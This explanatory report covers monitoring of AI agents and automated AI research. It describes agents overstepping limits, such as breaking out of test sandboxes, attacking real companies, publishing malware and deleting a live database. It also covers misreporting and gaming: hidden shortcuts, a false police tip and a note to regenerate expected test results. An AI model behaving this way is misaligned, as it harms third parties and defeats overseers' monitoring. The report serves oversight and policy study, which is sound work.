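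Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor that reads this reasoning may learn what an agent intends before the agent does anything wrong. Such a monitor also complements a classifier that looks only at actions. The classifier can still catch a model that hides its intentions if it breaks a rule, such as one against deleting data. The monitor may catch a model that states its plan in its reasoning, even when each of its actions looks harmless.

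A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only while it reflects what the model is doing, and training can make it less accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor reading the reasoning would have reported an improvement while missing a larger share of the shortcuts.

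Anthropic had a similar accident in the spring, when it found that it had mistakenly trained on models' reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It traced the problem to errors in the training software, which it rebuilt during a freeze of about a month.

Models are also becoming harder to monitor in general, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

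Instead of relying on what a model writes, researchers can look at activity inside its network. Anthropic already bases monitors in its products on tools that translate some of this activity into text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

### The cybersecurity incidents of July 2026

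On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later published a short independent investigation. The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found three cases of unauthorised access that it had missed.

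According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three cases began with exercises in which Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's network. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

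- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional one. In four separate runs it obtained passwords or other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Each time, its reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. Early in the run it had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was part of the simulation.
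- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. Later in the run it concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

The most recent of the three models behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging, but the models faced different situations. The cases also show that the first check in the table is unreliable when an agent is wrong about where it is. Only one of the three models stopped on its own, and it did so after it had already broken in.

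Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three cases by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so the company had gone about three months without reading its own records in which a model wrote that its target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the affected companies, and neither had noticed the incidents.

Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, which explains why spot checks hadn't found them. Until then, the company had mostly checked its evaluations with automated reviews of a sample of transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic later searched much more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company found four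 cases, all in exercises from the same partner.

Anthropic then built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company made a similar monitor for training, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also extended after-the-fact review to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and moved riskier tests into stronger sandboxes. Before each evaluation, outside testers must now confirm that the sandbox is closed. They must also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as statements that may turn out to be false.

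### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, from a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted.

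Claude's false belief that it was in a simulation at least partly explained the July cases. The Institute tested that explanation by replaying its scenario and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Because a model can call an action harmful and still take it, a company can learn only a limited amount by asking. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to situations they take to be real.

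The models in the Institute's test and in Anthropic's three cases ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with released products, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The incidents are therefore evidence about how companies monitor their tests, and only indirect evidence about the risk to ordinary customers.

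### The false police tip

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the form for tips, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

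Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions to the model, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. A person would probably have understood that sending a false murder tip wasn't allowed.

Nobody noticed the tip at the time. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic reportedly found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and called the delay unacceptable.

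The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers these cases much less serious than the July ones and says the effects were minimal.

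Afterwards the company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitors reliably catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Southern (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the behaviour occurred in ordinary internal use, which the internet cutoff for evaluations doesn't cover.

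The three July cases involved advanced models breaking into computer systems, which security monitors are designed to detect. Submitting a form, however, is normal for an agent. To detect what was wrong with this submission, a monitor would have had to recognise that the page belonged to the police, that the case was real and that Claude had invented the memory.

### Accidents in ordinary use

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the agent wrongly told him that he couldn't restore them. The accident came to light because Lemkin described it publicly. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating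 customers' development databases from their live ones. This is a form of sandboxing, which protects live data even when monitoring fails to catch a delete command.

There is no good public count of such accidents. Anthropic's closest figures come from Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, on accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the rate across all sessions must be much lower, and they leave out any harm the safety systems missed. People who keep manual approval may also work on more sensitive systems, which could explain part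 of the difference.

Auto mode has also stopped accidents at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand computing units and queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

Testing a model before release can remove some of the risk that monitoring would otherwise have to catch. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what it was authorised to do.

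### How far monitoring supports a claim of low risk

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the danger from its own models. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), rates the risk of catastrophic damage from models with harmful aims or habits as low, partly on the grounds that monitors and other controls would probably limit the harm.

METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They give less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of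 the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the risk will rise as models improve, unless monitoring improves too. But METR's conclusion is a judgement from a fairly brief review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access the company has since offered outside evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the review's conclusions didn't change during that process.

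Even a good monitor can catch problems only in the agents it covers. The Risk Report discloses a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Changes to memory and skills

None of the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI describe appears to track changes to an agent's memory or skills as a separate kind of event. Claude Code's classifier skips edits inside the project folder, so it doesn't check an agent's changes to skill files stored there. In Codex, the reviewer never sees notes that the agent already has permission to write, because they need no approval. Code review covers some of this gap when a team stores its agents' skills with its code, because someone can then reject a proposed change to a skill.

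A monitor may also miss the effects of a bad update. The coding agent that saved the note "Always regenerate the expected results before running the tests" would later run two ordinary commands inside its own project, one to regenerate the results and one to run the tests. A classifier that checked each command separately would be right to allow both, and a reviewer reading the transcript would see the agent follow its notes and pass its tests. A reviewer could see the harm only by comparing the agent's work before and after it saved the note.

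Companies could make that comparison possible by recording every change to a saved note or skill and which later runs loaded it. A reviewer who found a bad run could then look up every other run that loaded the same note or skill. Without such a record, companies would have to search the transcripts again, as Anthropic did in July, and would need to know what to look for.

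## How far AI companies let agents do AI research

The biggest change an AI company can make to its agents is to replace the model they run on, and agents now do much of the work of building the replacement. People still decide what to train and whether to release it, but they increasingly judge work they didn't do themselves.

### From a question to a new model

AI research works in a loop. Suppose a team wants its next model to make fewer mistakes when it reads tables. Someone suggests training it on more spreadsheets, then writes code to prepare the spreadsheets and train some small test models on them. The team runs the experiment twenty times with different settings, and three of the test models do better than before. Those three may have learned to read tables, or they may have been lucky or seen the test questions during training. If the team believes the result, it adds spreadsheets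 to the training of the next large model, which may then help the team research its next question.

The table shows who does each step, going by what Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 about their own work.

| Step | What agents do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Suggest next steps within a project | Setting priorities and deciding which problems matter |
| Write code | Write most of it and check it for bugs | Setting the goal, directing and reviewing |
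| Run experiments | Run and repeat them, and sometimes design them | Usually the goal and the scoring rules |
| Judge results | Test explanations and report findings | Deciding which results to trust and when to give up on an approach |
| Change the next model | Write and repair training code | Deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy |

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers still set the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. OpenAI also says its staff choose which ideas and results to pursue. Neither the usage data nor either company's figures separate agents that update themselves from other agents.

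### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of this loop Claude has taken over. Its R&D Automation Index starts from about 15,000 model-development tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. Anthropic arranged them in a tree of 542 nodes, of which 378 are the finest categories, according to IT之家. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate copy of Claude gave each kind of task an automation level from AL0 to AL5, and Anthropic compared these levels with ratings from its staff.

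In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work that Anthropic measured (AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous (AL5). That leaves about 64% at AL3, which was still the most common level by a wide margin.

The result depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between AL3 and AL4. If Claude wrongly graded one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and never graded an AL4 task as AL3, the true shares would be about 71% AL3 and 19% AL4, rather than the measured 64% and 26%.

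Using a separate copy of Claude to grade an investigation prevents a copy from grading its own work, but both copies may misread a record in the same way. Some of the records may also be Claude's own accounts of what it did. Staff ratings are a useful check, especially if staff give them before seeing Claude's grades. A stronger check would be to have outside researchers grade a random sample of tasks from the original records, ideally with another company's model grading the same sample.

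A steady bias in the grader couldn't easily make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the upward trend is more believable than the percentages themselves. But part of the rise may come from new work, because Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, they used it to make more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If an index counts many jobs like that, the share led by AI can rise even if people hand over none of their old tasks.

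The index can also hide how much the remaining decisions matter. Choosing whether to start a very expensive training run might be one node among hundreds, but a mistake there would affect everything that follows.

### Code, and who reads it

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Many of its staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

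Writing code is also only part of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Amdahl's law describes this limit, and Anthropic has run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the bottleneck there.

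Thomas Kwa of METR gets a somewhat higher figure from the same data. Kwa (2026) argues that, under each of several standard economic models, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents can produce long programs so easily. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

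Anthropic has responded to the review bottleneck by having an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. When the company looked back at past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. That is a real gain, since the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. But the finding doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to read. As Claude writes more of the code, the reviewer may also overlook the same mistakes Claude makes as the author, and a test on bugs that people wrote wouldn't reveal this.

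### Running experiments and choosing them

Agents do best when someone has already set the goal and decided how to score the results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The agent can measure every attempt, so it can try many ideas and keep the few that work.

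Claude agents also designed the experiments in the April 2026 safety project, where they closed 97% of the performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is an important limitation for the loop because a company can only use a finding in its next model if it still works at full size. Checking that is expensive, and people still decide which findings are worth checking.

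Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement too. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed several Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

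Claude's 64% win rate doesn't show that it is a better researcher than the people it works with, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. The test is more useful for comparing models. With 129 cases, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI research back much, because big ideas arrive years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That plausibly describes recent progress, but it's less clear that a company could make thousands of these fixes well without good judgement about which ones matter. Anthropic acknowledges that current training methods may never produce such judgement.

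### OpenAI's research intern and Google DeepMind

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", meeting a goal it had set the previous autumn. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. "Intern" is a reasonable word for the current system, since people still assign the work and agents working without help fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks.

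By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to eWeek. The Rundown AI explains that OpenAI adds up the agents' running time and divides it into eight-hour days, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours. That total is spread over several agents running at once and includes failed attempts. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's own cost for this computing isn't public.

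The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures because research has many other bottlenecks. It also says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), Fortune (2026) reports. In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which also tracks how researchers divide their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capabilities index.

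Google DeepMind has reported that AI directly sped up the training of its successors. Its 2025 announcement of AlphaEvolve said that the system had found a way to make one important operation in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. This is another example of Amdahl's law, in which a large speedup in one step may do little for the whole loop. The announcement describes selected successes, so it doesn't show what share of Google DeepMind's research AI now leads.

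### METR's estimate of the acceleration

All the evidence so far concerns the inputs to AI research, but METR has tried to measure the results by asking whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

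METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The next table compares this with other estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the two from the August Risk Report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the one from the Haiku system card, a document Anthropic published with a small model.

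| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version | 1.97 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku | About 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

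METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If we apply that to the main estimate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

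METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal that important evidence was missing. It also says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

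### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR gives two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including competitors' models would hide some of Anthropic's progress. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

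Progress has also sped up before without agents doing most of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. A new training method could have had a similar effect in 2025. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within the faster period, and the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

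METR's report added unreleased models, which continued the faster trend, though outsiders have to rely on Anthropic for those models' scores. Mowshowitz thinks that before the report, it was fair to read the public models as showing a single jump with Mythos and little other change in the rate of progress. A larger model might produce a jump like that once, after which progress would return to normal.

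METR's result also covers only well-specified tasks. Benchmark scores could grow twice as fast while the ability to do messy work grows much more slowly.

A doubling still seems more likely than no acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The 80% figure is the weaker part of METR's conclusion, because the public has seen almost none of the reasons for it.

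### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers considerably more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Let c be the yearly growth from computing power and s the growth from better methods, measured so that the total is c + s. Doubling the total without faster growth in computing power requires s to rise to 2s + c. If c was between half of s and equal to it, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
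2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is 10 times.

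A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher gets ten days of thinking, talking and coding done in a day. This is worth more than having ten researchers instead of one, because ten people have to coordinate.

The second step affects the answer most. If labour mattered more than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the researchers would have to be about 2.7 to 4.8 times as fast, instead of 4 to 9 times. If labour mattered less, they would have to be even faster than that 4 to 9 times.

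Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Such reports have been poor evidence in the past. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that staff were getting four hours' work done in each hour. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

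Cotra's simplest extrapolation is that if each improvement speeds up the next, AI will reach superintelligence within a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. The extrapolation is the least secure part of the argument, because direct tests of whether improved agents are better at improving agents have so far given mixed results, and slow code review has already held up the rest of the work.

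### Company thresholds and outside evaluators

AI companies mostly set their own limits on automated research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risk from more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

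The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report said that research was significantly faster but had not doubled in speed. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this, partly because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests. The private version was less certain still. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and described a speedup of more than twofold as plausible. By November, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

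METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The AECI estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it can't show whether the company is above or below two. A rule that depends on such a measurement needs to specify what happens when the result is unclear and who makes that decision, which is currently Anthropic itself.

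Outside evaluators could make such decisions harder to dispute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, so they can verify its safety practices and monitor figures such as the automation index. Its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* says that six METR staff already have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require only narrow redactions, whereas in the acceleration assessment it could remove any non-public information. OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

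Evaluators of this kind can report that a company has crossed its threshold, but they can't make it slow down. They also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to publish something damaging. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, which would at least give the evidence to people who could act on it.

### Proposals to slow the loop

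On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By September it had 1,386 names, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month. He argued that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, and also pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

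In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei sets out possible laws, including required risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

Such a wait, if its length is fixed, slows development proportionally more as research speeds up. If a company finishes a much stronger model every 180 days and needs each one's help to build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would cut the number of new models per year by 25% to 33%. If automation shortened the cycle to 60 days, the same wait would cut the number by 50% to 60%. The actual effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

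The wait would also give testers time to find problems, though maybe not enough. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about three months to find the earliest of the break-ins it disclosed in July. A 60-day wait would have ended before Anthropic found either, unless the wait had made the company look harder.

The White House has obtained commitments from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have auditors a month before those standards exist. Both dates come from a voluntary accord that the companies signed in September. Neither deadline restricts how much research an agent may do, but auditors could check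 whether companies keep to the limits they set themselves.

### Objections to these limits

Anthropic itself makes the most common argument against slowing down alone, that a halt by one company would only change who leads. It says it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware thinks they obviously won't. Verification is the hard part because a company could agree to limit automated research and then continue it in its own data centres. The automation index, or something like it, might help if outsiders could check the underlying records at every company.

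David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that established companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. This is a reasonable concern about audits and licences, which have fixed costs. It applies less to a wait between models, which would mainly slow the companies that already have the strongest ones.

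Limits on automated AI research could also delay useful work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and Anthropic's April project is an early example. A law could exempt safety research, but the same agents, code and computing often serve both safety research and AI development. Anthropic publishes how it divides its computing power between the two, but warns that the split is a poor guide to total effort because safety work usually needs less computing.

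Defining what a limit would forbid is also hard. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. An agent that invents a new training method clearly helps build the next model, but so does one that repairs a crashed training job or finds a bug in the code that stores the data. If a law covered all of these, engineers at Anthropic would have to go back to an older model for much of their daily work during each wait. If it covered only new methods, agents could still do most of the incremental work that, by Anthropic's account, produces most of the progress.
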